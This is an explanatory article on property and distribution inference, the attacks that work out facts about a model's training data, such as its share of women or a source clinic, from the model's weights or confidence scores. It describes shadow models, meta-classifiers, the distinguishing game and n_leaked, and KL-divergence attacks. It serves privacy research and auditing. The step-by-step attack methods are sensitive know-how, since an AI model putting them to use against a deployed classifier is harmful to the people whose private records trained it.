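# Inferring the properties and sources of a training dataset by querying the trained model

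## What a model can reveal about its dataset as a whole

Developers train a machine-learning model by gathering a dataset of examples and running an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs fit the examples. They usually keep the data private when they release the model, but the weights depend on the data, and so does every answer the model gives. Since 2013 researchers have shown that someone who never sees the dataset can sometimes work out facts about it as a whole, such as what share of the records describe women, or whether a particular company supplied some of them.

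Take a hospital that trains a model to diagnose a disease and offers it to outside doctors through a web page. The model is a classifier, meaning that it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "disease" and "no disease". Many classifiers also return a confidence score for each class, for instance 0.83 for disease and 0.17 for no disease. An outsider with an account can submit patients, real or invented, and note what comes back. That outsider might want to know any of four quite different things:

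- Was this particular patient's record in the training data? (*membership inference*)
- What is the missing value in this patient's record, say the result of a genetic test? (*attribute inference*)
- What share of the patients were women? (*property inference*)
- Did the clinic across town supply any of the records? (*origin inference*)

Membership and attribute inference concern individuals, and the harm is easy to see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that if a model is trained on data from a medical study of a rare disease, merely learning that someone's record was included is a privacy problem. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) gives an example of attribute inference in which an attacker knows a person's age and sex from social media and uses the model to infer the person's genotype.

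Property inference aims to learn a fact about the dataset as a whole, not about any individual in it. That fact is most often the property ratio, the fraction of training records that have some attribute. For example, a model trained on hospital records might reveal that 70% of the patients were women without identifying any of them. The property can also be something other than a ratio. In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) inferred the average number of links per paper in a citation network. Whether such leaks harm anyone is disputed.

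Origin inference tests whether data from a particular source went into training. In *Data Origin Inference in Machine Learning*, Xu and Li (2022) count as an origin either whoever generated the data or whatever the data describe, so in a collection of restaurant reviews, each reviewer and each restaurant is an origin. They assume that the tester has other samples from the same origin but none of the actual training records, which distinguishes the task from membership inference. Someone checking on the clinic across town would bring the clinic's records of other patients and look for signs in the model's behaviour that similar records went into training.

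Detecting a source could formally be treated as estimating a ratio, with "came from this clinic" as the property and the question being whether its ratio is above zero. In practice the two tasks differ, because a clinic that supplied fifty of a hundred thousand records hardly changes any ratio, yet its records may have left a trace in the model that someone with more of the clinic's data could recognise.

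The literature uses several names for this kind of inference. Many papers use "distribution inference" where others use "property inference", and NIST treats the terms as synonyms. Suri and Evans note that some authors have also called it "attribute inference", which invites confusion with guessing one person's missing value. They prefer "distribution inference" because, in their account, the attacker learns about the distribution from which the records came, and the dataset is only a sample from it. The sample usually differs little from the distribution. If a hospital draws 10,000 records from a population that is half women, the share of women in the sample will be within one percentage point of half about 95% of the time. From here on, "property inference", the older name, covers both.

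### What the attacker sees and what the attacker brings

By convention, the person studying the model is called the "attacker" and the model is called the "target model", even when the attacker is an authorized auditor. Attackers have different levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the parameters and can see the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. Customers can have this access when a model runs on their own devices, as *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) mentions. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like the outsider with an account at the hospital's web page. Label-only access is more limited, because the page shows only "disease" or "no disease", without confidence scores.

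Attackers also need something to compare the target model with. They use auxiliary data, which are records that resemble the training data but don't overlap with them. For the hospital, these might be patient records from elsewhere. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) list other ways to get such records in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*. An attacker who knows roughly how common each attribute is can generate artificial records to match. One who doesn't know this can generate random inputs and keep adjusting them until the target model classifies them with high confidence. Suri and Evans insist that the attacker's and target's records not overlap, because an attack may otherwise succeed by recognising shared records, and the experimenter will mistake this for knowledge of the whole dataset.

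Most attacks then follow the same procedure. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) explains it with an example much like the hospital's, in which the attacker wants to know whether more than half of the training records describe women.

1. From the auxiliary data, the attacker draws many training sets, half of them with more than 50% women and half with less.
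2. On each set the attacker trains a model for the same task as the target, with the same design if possible. These are the shadow models. They have to be reasonably good at the task, because in a barely trained model the weights may have moved too little to show any pattern.
3. The attacker turns each shadow model into a list of numbers. With white-box access the list can be the weights. With black-box access it can be the model's confidence scores on a fixed batch of inputs.
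4. Each list now has a known label, "more than half women" or "less", so the attacker can train another classifier to predict the label from the list. This is the meta-classifier, a model whose inputs are descriptions of other models.
5. The attacker makes the same kind of list from the target and gives it to the meta-classifier, which returns a guess.

The attacker does not need to understand why a surplus of women changes the model, because the meta-classifier picks up whatever regularity there is. However, the guess depends on how closely the shadow models resemble the target, and the attacker has to think of the property beforehand, since a meta-classifier cannot produce a list of a dataset's secrets. Suri and Evans write that attackers need "hypotheses worth testing", and their formal version of the task has the attacker choose between two candidate distributions.

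### Accents, network traffic and trade secrets

The method goes back to *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015), which was motivated by commercial competition rather than privacy. In its example, a company's speech recogniser beats a rival's although both use the same well-known algorithms, so the advantage must lie in the training data. The question is whether the rival could buy the product, take it apart and find out what was special about the data.

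Ateniese and colleagues tried this on speech recognisers of the kind then standard, which held a separate statistical model (a hidden Markov model) for each phoneme, or basic sound, of English. Using 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, an open collection, they trained some recognisers only on Indian-accented English and others only on different accents. The training data had no field for accent. They then represented each phoneme's model as a row of 25 means and 25 variances, and trained a decision tree, a classifier built from a branching series of simple tests, to tell which group of recognisers each row came from. The tree labelled 922 of 1,016 test rows correctly, or 91%. When they kept only the five phonemes on which the accents differed most, it labelled 306 of 314 correctly, or 97%, and shrank from more than 811 nodes to 21.

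Their other target classifier sorted internet connections into web browsing and DNS traffic (the lookups that turn a site's name into an address). They built 70 training sets. In half of them all the web traffic went to Google's search engine, and in the other half none of it did, so telling the two kinds apart is close to identifying where the data came from. The classifiers were support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes and store the training examples nearest to it. The meta-classifier assigned 96% of 5,291 stored examples to the right kind of training set.

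These figures count phonemes and stored examples, so it is hard to say how often the attack would have been right about a whole model. It might well have been right more often, since an attacker could take a majority vote over all the rows from one model. Other features of the experiments made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The candidates were all-or-nothing cases, and Ateniese and colleagues conceded that models with such lopsided training would probably perform badly and were unlikely to appear in a commercial product. They could not test a real product because they lacked legal permission. The traffic experiment is also weaker evidence than the accent experiment that a model can absorb a fact about its dataset that it was not trained to learn. A support vector machine contains some of its training records, and spotting Google traffic in readable records is much less surprising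 than inferring it from learned parameters.

### Neural networks and the order of neurons

The method did poorly on neural networks, which were by then becoming the dominant type of model. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, reports two explanations: that such networks have too many parameters for the meta-classifier to handle, and that the same network can take a huge number of different forms. *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) addressed the second problem.

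In a fully connected network, each neuron takes in the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Suppose that one neuron in a middle layer responds to the patient's age and its neighbour to blood pressure. If the two swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the list of weights changes but the network computes the same function. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a study of defences, explains why this makes the attack harder: each shadow model is trained separately and will most likely end up with its neurons in a different order, so a meta-classifier that reads the raw weights has to find the same pattern in different positions. Berthold, following the design that Ganju and colleagues used, trained small networks with middle layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The neurons of such a network can be arranged in 32! × 16! × 8! different orders, or about 2 × 10⁵³, without changing the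 function.

The way out was a meta-classifier that ignores order, a property known as permutation invariance. For this Ganju and colleagues drew on Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, who studied functions whose input is a set, with no first or last element. Such a function can take the form

ρ( Σ φ(x) )

where x runs over the elements of the set. Here the elements are the neurons of one layer. A small neural network, φ, converts each neuron's weights into a short list of numbers, and the meta-classifier adds these lists up across the layer. A sum comes out the same in whatever order one adds, so the shuffling of neurons no longer matters. Each layer has its own φ, and a final network, ρ, takes the sums from all the layers and produces the guess. Because one φ serves every neuron in its layer, the meta-classifier also has far fewer parameters to learn, which helps with the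 other difficulty.

In his master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), Ganju compared the set-based version with sorting the neurons into a standard order and with treating the network as a graph. The set-based version extracted the most. According to *Inference Attacks*, it raised the bottom of the accuracy range by 30 percentage points over the baseline and the top by 27. The case studies were more realistic than all-Indian speech recognisers. From a classifier that detects smiles, Ganju and colleagues could infer something about how attractive the people in the training photographs were. From one that detects Bitcoin mining by a computer's performance counters, they could tell whether the training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre (two processor flaws made public in 2018), which would be useful to an intruder.

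The attack required 800 shadow models for each candidate distribution, and the target networks had only two or three layers. Suri and Evans later extended it to image classifiers of up to eight layers. They reproduced the published accuracies with the earlier experimental designs, but performance fell significantly once they made sure that attacker and target shared no records, that datasets were random samples, and that all datasets were the same size. If these conditions are not met, a meta-classifier may be detecting some other difference between the two groups of models without the experimenter knowing.

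### Doing without the weights

All of this requires the model's weights, which the hospital with the web page does not release. Zhang and colleagues showed that the same method also works with the model's answers. They considered organisations that pool their data, such as two banks that jointly train a money-laundering detector under cryptographic protection, so that neither sees the other's customers. Each bank can still query the finished model. Because a single answer reveals little about a dataset, Zhang and colleagues gave their meta-classifier the answers to a whole batch of inputs. They needed only 100 shadow models and fewer than 1,000 queries.

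In most of their tests, Suri and colleagues inferred properties of the training data more accurately by querying a model than by reading its weights. In one test, they trained models on Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had, then tried to tell models whose training data were 50% female from models whose training data were 20% female. A new attack that used only confidence scores was right 89.3% of the time, while the permutation-invariant meta-classifier, which reads all the weights, was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. Reading the weights worked better in some other tests, such as one on celebrity photographs where the property was the share of people with wavy hair. There it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for querying.

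Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and collect its answers, so the weights contain at least as much information as the answers. The hospital result therefore means that the meta-classifier failed to find information that was in the weights. A low score for one attack is weak evidence that a dataset's properties can't be inferred from the model.

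## The distinguishing game and the measurement of leakage

An attack that is right 89% of the time may be impressive or trivial, depending on which datasets it had to distinguish. A single record is enough to distinguish an all-female dataset from an all-male one, but distinguishing a dataset that is 50% women from one that is 52% takes thousands of records. Comparing attacks therefore requires a fixed task and a score that accounts for the task's difficulty. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) proposed the task, and a longer paper by Suri and Evans from the same year added the score.

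They took the form of the task from cryptography, where researchers define security through games. One player hides a secret, the other tries to guess it, and a system is secure if nobody can guess much better than chance. In the hospital's case, let D be the public, general distribution of patient records. Two functions, G0 and G1, each turn D into a different distribution. G0 might resample the patients so that 50% are women, and G1 so that 20% are. The trainer and the attacker both know D, G0 and G1. The game runs as follows.

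1. The trainer tosses a fair coin, b, which comes up 0 or 1.
2. The trainer draws a dataset from G_b(D), so the coin decides whether the records come from the 50% version or the 20% version.
3. The trainer trains a model on that dataset.
4. The attacker receives the model or, in the black-box version, permission to query it.
5. The attacker applies some procedure to the model and announces a guess, b̂. The attacker wins if b̂ = b.

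The coin flip is the only secret in this game. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) still uses the game, and describes G0 and G1 as defining the set of hypotheses while the trainer's choice between them stays hidden.

The attacker's score is called the advantage:

Adv = | Pr[b̂ = 1 when b = 1] − Pr[b̂ = 1 when b = 0] |

Someone who always answers "1" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does someone who guesses at random. Because of the absolute value, an attacker who is always wrong has an advantage of 1, which is fair because that attacker only has to reverse the answer. With a fair coin and an attack that beats chance, the advantage is twice the distinguishing accuracy minus one, so 89.8% accuracy is an advantage of 0.796. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such games, gives a version for attackers who could already guess well without the model: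 subtract the baseline success rate from the attacker's, then divide by one minus the baseline. If nine hospitals in ten are known to have balanced data, the baseline is 90%, so an attacker who is right 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2.

A property ratio fits into the game as a mixture. Suri and colleagues write the training distribution as

α · D₊ + (1 − α) · D₋

where D₊ is the distribution of records with the property, D₋ is the distribution of records without it, and α is the chance that the next record comes from D₊. For the hospital, D₊ is female patients and D₋ is male patients. G0 sets α to 0.5 and G1 sets it to 0.2. If one candidate has α = 0, the attacker is asking whether the property occurs in the data at all, a special case that *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) lists under the name "property existence".

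The mixture assumes that the women in both candidates come from the same distribution, D₊, so changing α changes only their proportion. Real hospitals differ in other ways too. One with 20% women might be a veterans' hospital, whose patients also differ in age and illness, and an attack that worked on it might be detecting those differences instead of the proportion of women.

### What counts as leakage

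The hospital's model is meant to convey facts about a distribution. If smokers have the disease twice as often as non-smokers, a good model gives smokers higher risk scores. Any doctor with an account can see this pattern, and nobody would call doing so an attack. Suri and Evans acknowledge at the start of both papers that property inference is hard to distinguish from the purpose of statistical machine learning, which is to learn the properties of distributions. They conclude that their definition gives a precise way to separate the two.

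It doesn't, as far as I can construct a test of it from the smoking example.

Let G0 be a population in which smokers have twice the disease rate of non-smokers, and let G1 be a population in which smoking makes no difference. The attacker submits the same patient twice, once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and compares the scores. The attacker's advantage is close to 1, and it rises as the model predicts disease more accurately. The advantage is calculated in the same way as for the share of women, with no term for the information the model was meant to reveal.

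Other definitions make that judgement explicit. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) defines the target of property inference as a property that the model's producer "did not intend to share". In *Distribution inference risks*, Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022) advise trainers to ask whether there is an "adversary of interest", meaning someone seeking information that the trainer considers confidential. They note that when the candidates differ in the relationship the model should learn, a perfect model leaks the most.

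In the game, this judgement falls to whoever chooses G0 and G1. Suri and Evans let the attacker choose any pair that seems worth testing. A high advantage therefore shows that the attacker can use the model to tell the two candidates apart, but someone still has to argue that the difference was secret. Some experts would resist that argument for almost any fact about a population. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues write of learning such facts, "It is not a privacy compromise, it is science," in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a statement with ten signatories.

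The game is more useful for separating facts about a distribution from facts about individual records. Salem and colleagues proved that protection against membership inference does not imply protection against property inference, or the reverse. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a trained model, does not imply protection against property inference either. A model can satisfy that limit and still reveal the share of women among the patients in its training data, because that share barely depends on any one patient.

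### Counting leaked records

The choice of G0 and G1 also determines how hard the game is. Naidu, for example, tested a defence with candidates that each contained a single demographic group, which makes the potential leakage as large as possible. Suri and Evans wanted a score that would account for such differences, so they compared each attack with inference from records drawn directly from the training distribution. Their measure, n_leaked, is meant to be the number of these records that would allow equally accurate inference.

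The derivation starts from how much one record can reveal. With candidates of 50% and 20% women, a woman's record is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely under the first as under the second. A man's record is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under the second as under the first. Evidence from independent records multiplies, so these factors limit how strongly n records can favour either candidate. A standard inequality turns that into a limit on the accuracy, ω, of any test that uses n records:

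ω ≤ ½ + ½ √(1 − qⁿ)

Here q is the larger of two ratios: the smaller share of women divided by the larger, and the smaller share of men divided by the larger. For 50% against 20% these are 0.4 and 0.625, so q = 0.625. Suri and Evans put an attack's measured accuracy in place of ω, treat the limit as an equality and solve for n:

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log q

Suri and colleagues reached 89.8% accuracy on census data with these two shares, which gives −1.004 / −0.470, or about 2.1 records. The table compares this and two other cases with the number of records the best possible test would need, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution.

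| Candidate shares of women | Accuracy | n_leaked | Records actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 100% | 95% | 2.4 | 4 |
| 50% or 20% | 89.8% | 2.1 | 16 |
| 50% or 52% | 95% | 42 | about 6,800 |

Suri and Evans give the first result as about 3. They point out that, as one would hope, the measure gives the same accuracy more weight when the candidates are closer together. But the measure is much too low as a count of records. Anyone who drew 42 records and tried to tell 50% from 52% would be right only about 55% of the time.

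The gap arises because the formula inverts a loose upper limit on accuracy. The limit treats every record as if it favoured the right answer as strongly as the most favourable kind of record could. But when the candidates are 50% and 52%, each woman's record slightly favours 52% and each man's slightly favours 50%, so most of the evidence cancels out. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the standard result that the number of records needed is roughly one divided by the square of the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Halving the difference between two nearby shares therefore quadruples the number of records needed, but only doubles n_leaked. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the theory to candidates that are not equally likely beforehand, which would suit an attacker with a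 prior suspicion.

This matters because a small n_leaked, such as "two records", can seem reassuring, yet the attack in the table does as well as someone holding 16 records from the training distribution. For weak attacks, the reassurance can still be justified. In one of Suri and Evans's census tests, a meta-classifier distinguished training data that was 20% women from data that was 90% women with 70% accuracy, an n_leaked of 0.17. Someone holding a single record would be right 85% of the time by guessing "90%" if it described a woman and "20%" if it described a man.

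### Networks and average degree

In a citation network, each paper is a node, each citation is a link, and a node's degree is its number of links. The average degree describes how the papers are connected, so no yes-or-no question about individual papers captures it. The game still applies, because G0 and G1 can be any two distributions. Suri and Evans set the average degree to 13 for one candidate and to a whole number between 9 and 17 for the other, and made the networks by removing nodes with many or few links.

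To calculate n_leaked they treated a network as a sample of degrees that follow Zipf's law, under which a degree of k has a probability proportional to 1/kˢ, up to some maximum N. The exponent s controls how rare highly connected nodes are. Writing H(N, s) for the sum of 1/kˢ from k = 1 to N, the average degree is H(N, s − 1) / H(N, s). If two networks share the same exponent but have different maximum degrees, the earlier formula for n_leaked applies with

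q = H(N₀, s) / H(N₁, s)

where N₀ is the smaller maximum. With s = 1 and maximum degrees of 10 and 20, the average degrees are about 3.4 and 5.6, and q is 0.81. An attack with 95% accuracy then has an n_leaked of about 8, now counted in nodes. When the exponents differ, the formula needs a correction term.

The result depends on the degrees following Zipf's law and on treating nodes as independent draws, although every link affects the degrees of two nodes. Suri and Evans also attacked the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, but they had no way to calculate n_leaked for it.

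### Estimating a share directly

An attacker usually wants to know what the share of women is, and has no reason to think it must be one of two values. For attacks that return an estimate, Suri and Evans use a different formula:

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / squared error

Estimating the share of women from n randomly drawn records gives an average squared error of α(1 − α)/n, so n_leaked is the sample size that would give the attack's error. If the true share is 50% and the attack's estimate is off by 5 percentage points, n_leaked is 0.25/0.0025 = 100. If the true share is 10%, the same error gives 36, because sampling estimates a rare property more precisely.

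The two formulas give values on different scales. On X-rays of children's hands, the same estimating attack had an n_leaked of 269 when Suri and Evans scored its estimates, and 15 when they used those estimates to choose between two candidates. Comparing an estimating attack with a distinguishing attack by n_leaked is therefore misleading.

The estimation formula can also produce a high n_leaked for an attack that learns nothing from the model. An attacker who ignores the model and always answers "50%" gets an n_leaked of 24 when the true share is 40%, and an infinite one when it is 50%. This affected a published result. Suri and Evans estimated the share of white people in census data with an average squared error of 0.091, barely better than the 0.1 expected from always answering 50%, yet the n_leaked for that attack was 6.0.

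Hartmann and colleagues avoid this problem by building the blind guess into the definition. In their version of the game, the trainer picks a value r at random from any set of possibilities, which can be two candidates, ten, or every share from 0 to 1. The trainer draws the dataset from the distribution with that value, and the attacker returns an estimate, r̂. A distance d measures how far off the estimate is, and the advantage is the average improvement over the best guess made without the model:

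Adv = E[ d₀ − d(r, r̂) ]

where d₀ is the average distance of that best blind guess. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely and d is the absolute difference, the best blind guess is 50%, which is off by 25 points on average, so d₀ = 0.25. An attack that is off by 5 points on average has an advantage of 0.20 out of a possible 0.25. The distance can also compare whole distributions, which allows for properties that no single number describes.

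With two candidates, this advantage equals accuracy minus one half. Hartmann and colleagues write that it matches Suri and Evans's advantage except for the sign, but it is also half the size, so figures from papers that use different definitions need converting before comparison.

The blind guess is a good baseline only if the assumptions behind it are realistic. Few people would think a general hospital equally likely to have 3% and 50% female patients. If the share is known to lie between 45% and 55%, answering "50%" is off by just 2.5 points on average, so an attack with an average error of 5 points is less accurate than the blind guess.

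### Sources as candidates

Hartmann and colleagues also use the game to define a form of origin inference that they call distributional membership inference. One candidate dataset combines records from every party, and the other leaves out the party in question. As in Xu and Li's version, the attacker does not have the records. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a database of cancer patients that holds several days of weight and blood-pressure readings for each person. An acquaintance could estimate someone's usual weight by eye, and their blood pressure from their weight and fitness, without knowing any of the readings. Detecting that person's contribution would reveal that they have cancer.

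Under this definition, an attacker can identify a source only if no other contributor's data follow the same distribution. If two clinics serve indistinguishable groups of patients, the attacker may detect that such records were used in training but cannot tell which clinic supplied them.

### What the attacker must already know

The game gives the attacker a lot of help, including the two candidate distributions, which Suri and Evans list as a limitation. An attacker choosing between 50% and 20% will return one of those answers even if the hospital's true share is 35%. The advantage does not measure this error because it assumes that one candidate is correct. Hartmann and colleagues' version avoids this problem by allowing a range of answers.

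The attacker's auxiliary data also resemble the trainer's data more closely in experiments than they would in practice. Suri and colleagues took them from the same collection as the trainer's records, with the same fields and recording methods. A rival trying to learn about the hospital's patients would more likely have records from another city, and a shadow model trained on them could differ from the target for reasons unrelated to the share of women.

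## How queries to a classifier expose its training distribution

An attacker who can only query the hospital's model has to use its answers to guess what the patients in its training data were like. Four of the attacks researchers have devised for this show how the method developed. The loss test and the threshold test reduce the answers to accuracy figures, while the meta-classifier and the KL divergence attack use the confidence scores. To compare them, suppose the attacker is choosing between "world 0", where 50% of the training records describe women, and "world 1", where 20% do.

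| Attack | What the model must return | Shadow models in the experiments | The attacker's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test | Class only | None | The world whose sample the model classifies more accurately |
| Threshold test | Class only | 50 per world | The world whose shadow models mostly fall on the same side of an accuracy cut-off |
| Meta-classifier | Confidence scores | 100 | The output of a classifier trained on shadow models' scores |
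| KL divergence attack | Confidence scores | 50 per world | The world whose shadow models give the most similar scores |

### Comparing accuracy on two samples

Models usually do better on data that resemble their training data. The loss test, which Suri and Evans introduced, relies only on this tendency. The attacker does not train shadow models, but needs patients with known diagnoses to count the model's mistakes.

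1. The attacker draws a sample S₀ with 50% women and a sample S₁ with 20% women.
2. The attacker submits both and works out the model's accuracy on each.
3. If accuracy is higher on S₁, the attacker guesses world 1, and otherwise world 0.

The attacker can also use the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, in place of accuracy.

The weakness of this rule shows up when the property is a ratio. Let a_w be the model's accuracy on women and a_m its accuracy on men. With large samples,

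acc(S₀) − acc(S₁) = (0.5 − 0.2) × (a_w − a_m)

so the attacker guesses 50% whenever the model diagnoses women more accurately than men, and 20% whenever it does worse on women. The test works only if the share of women in the training data decides which sex the model diagnoses better. Suppose instead that the disease is simply easier to recognise in women. A model from world 0 might be right about 90% of women and 80% of men, and a model from world 1 about 86% and 81%. Both do better on S₀, so the attacker guesses 50% every time and is right half the time. Suri and Evans ran into failures of this kind. When they tried to tell census data with no white people from data that were 87% white, the loss test was right 50.1% of the time.

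### Calibrating a cut-off

The threshold test, also from Suri and Evans, corrects for this by first finding out how accurate models from each world tend to be. The attacker trains a small batch of shadow models for each world and measures all of them on both samples. With the accuracies above, the averages would be:

| | Accuracy on S₀ (50% women) | Accuracy on S₁ (20% women) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models from world 0 | 85.0% | 82.0% |
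| Shadow models from world 1 | 83.5% | 82.0% |

The attacker keeps whichever sample separates the two groups of shadow models better, here S₀, and finds the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest of them, say 84.25%. If the target scores 84.9% on S₀, it falls on the same side as the world-0 models, and the attacker guesses world 0. In the census experiment where the loss test did no better than chance, the threshold test was right 92.4% of the time.

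A cut-off is useful only if the share of women affects accuracy more than other things do. Shadow models from the same world differ a little because training starts from random weights, and if their accuracy varies by two points, a gap of 1.5 points is hard to see. The hospital may also have trained on more records than the attacker could, in which case its model might score above 84.25% even with 20% women. The loss test is less affected by this problem because it compares the target only with itself. In one experiment, Suri and Evans attacked models that detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to infer the clustering coefficient of the training networks. The loss test, though cruder, was right 63% of the time, compared with about 51% for the threshold test. This is what one would expect if a cut-off calibrated on the attacker's networks did not carry over to the trainer's.

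Measuring only accuracy also discards most of what the model returns. Two models that each diagnose 850 of 1,000 patients correctly could disagree about 300 of them if they make their mistakes on different patients, and neither test would detect the difference.

### Training a classifier on the answers

The meta-classifier of Zhang and colleagues uses every answer separately. It follows the usual shadow-model procedure, with each model's confidence scores on a fixed, randomly chosen list of patients joined into one long row of numbers. *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers available:

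Pr(world 1) = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k + c)

Here s₁ to s_k are the scores in the row, and σ converts the total into a probability. The attacker fits the weights w and the constant c to the shadow models' rows. If the 417th patient tends to get a higher score from world-1 models, the 417th weight will be positive. The attacker guesses world 1 if the target's row gives a probability above one half. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis for any patient on the list, although training the shadow models still requires labelled records.

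The meta-classifier has many weights to fit and few examples to learn from. Each shadow model supplies one row, so 100 shadow models give 100 examples. If the model chooses among 20 surgical procedures and the attacker submits 1,000 patient records, each row holds 20,000 numbers. Many different sets of weights will then classify the shadow models perfectly, most of them by coincidence. This may be one reason the meta-classifier did no better than chance on the Texas hospital records, where the KL divergence attack of Suri and colleagues did well.

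More shadow models would help, but training them takes a lot of computation. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that a black-box attack on census data with 32 shadow models per ratio required 12.8 hours of training. The attack distinguished training sets that were 5% Black from those that were 15% Black with 86% accuracy, but did barely better than chance (51%) at distinguishing 30% women from 50%. To reduce the computation, the paper proposes training a few larger networks with two interchangeable components in each layer, so that each route through a network serves as another shadow model.

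Another option is to get more information from each shadow model. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much they had to alter each image before the classifier changed its answer, and added those distances to the row. In a test of inferring the share of animal pictures, accuracy rose from 89% to 96%. With black-box access, however, finding the distance for one image requires querying the model repeatedly with slightly different versions of that image.

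In *Property Inference as a Regression Problem*, Stock, Lange and colleagues had the meta-classifier estimate the share directly instead of choosing between two candidates. They trained 1,800 shadow models, 200 at each of nine shares from 10% to 90%. They found that the queries need not come from the same distribution as the training data, as long as the models give meaningful answers to them. This makes the attack easier, but the attacker still needs realistic data to train the shadow models.

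### Choosing what to ask

Zhang and colleagues picked their queries at random and left open whether an attacker could choose better ones. In principle an attacker could, because models from the two worlds might give quite different scores to a borderline patient, while a patient whom every model diagnoses with 99% confidence reveals almost nothing about the share of women. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) finds that sets of queries vary widely in how well they separate models, and gives a way to select informative ones and estimate how many queries an attacker needs.

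Optimising the queries can make predictions less accurate, though. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) took small networks that each reproduce a single picture, and tried to predict the type of clothing pictured by querying each network at 64 points. Accuracy was 83.2% with random points and 78.4% with points tuned for the task. They concluded that the tuned queries had overfitted to the networks used to tune them. Accuracy rose to 86.1% when they restricted the kinds of query that the tuning could produce. An attacker could tune queries in the same way on shadow models and send only the final queries to the target.

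### Letting pairs of shadow models vote

Suri and colleagues avoided the fitting problem by not training a meta-classifier. Their attack measures whether the target's scores look more like those of shadow models from world 0 or from world 1. They adapted it from a method in memorisation research that compared output probabilities in the same way to detect whether a record with a unique feature was in the training data.

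The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same classes. If N is a shadow model and M is the target, then for one patient

D(N ‖ M) = Σ N_c ln(N_c / M_c)

where N_c and M_c are the scores that the two models give to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The divergence is zero when the scores are identical and grows as they move apart.

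Take one patient and two classes, A and B. The target gives A a score of 0.65, a shadow model from world 0 gives it 0.60, and a shadow model from world 1 gives it 0.80. The corresponding scores for B are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.20.

- World 0: 0.60 ln(0.60/0.65) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.35) ≈ 0.005
- World 1: 0.80 ln(0.80/0.65) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.35) ≈ 0.054

The target is closer to the world-0 model, so this pair votes for world 0.

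In the full attack, each vote rests on many patients:

1. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each world.
2. The attacker draws a set of patients, half from each world, and submits them to the target and to every shadow model.
3. For each shadow model, the attacker averages the divergence from the target over all the patients.
4. The attacker pairs each world-0 model with each world-1 model and subtracts the second average from the first. A negative result is a vote for world 0 and a positive one is a vote for world 1.
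5. The attacker combines the votes and guesses the winner.

Fifty models per world make 2,500 pairs, and Suri and colleagues used a random 80% of them to save time. Their formula for the last step adds up the differences, but in the experiments they normalised the differences and took a vote, which worked better. The two methods can disagree. Suppose 49 of the world-0 models have a divergence of 0.01, one badly trained world-0 model has 2.0, and all the world-1 models have 0.03. The badly trained model raises the world-0 average to about 0.05, so adding up the differences favours world 1. In a simple vote, 98% of the pairs favour world 0.

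Suri and colleagues attribute the attack's success to these pairs, whose number grows with the square of the number of shadow models, but this is doubtful because all 2,500 differences come from the same 100 averages, one per shadow model. Pairing them adds no information about the target, and adding up the differences over all the pairs gives the same result as comparing the two group averages. The attack more likely succeeds because it uses the full scores, as the meta-classifier does, but has no weights to fit. This would also explain why it worked in most of their tests with only five shadow models per world.

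This attack is simple, but its accuracy depends on how closely the attacker's shadow models resemble the target. When the target was a two-layer neural network trained on census data, accuracy averaged 82.5% with shadow models of the same kind and 56.6% with linear ones. On celebrity photographs, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0% when the attacker built the shadow models on a pretrained face-recognition network but the target had been trained from scratch.

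The rule also picks the nearer world even when the target is close to neither. Suppose the hospital's model comes from world 1 and gives class A a score of 0.80, but the hospital softens all its scores to correct for overconfidence and displays 0.68. The divergence is 0.014 for the world-0 model and 0.036 for the world-1 model, so the pair wrongly votes for world 0.

### When the model returns only a class

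Suri and colleagues adapted the KL attack for cases where the confidence scores are hidden, which seems an obvious defense. If the page shows only "disease", the attacker could treat this as a score of 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, but the formula would then require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Suri and colleagues therefore used 0.99 and 0.01 instead, and left the rest of the attack unchanged.

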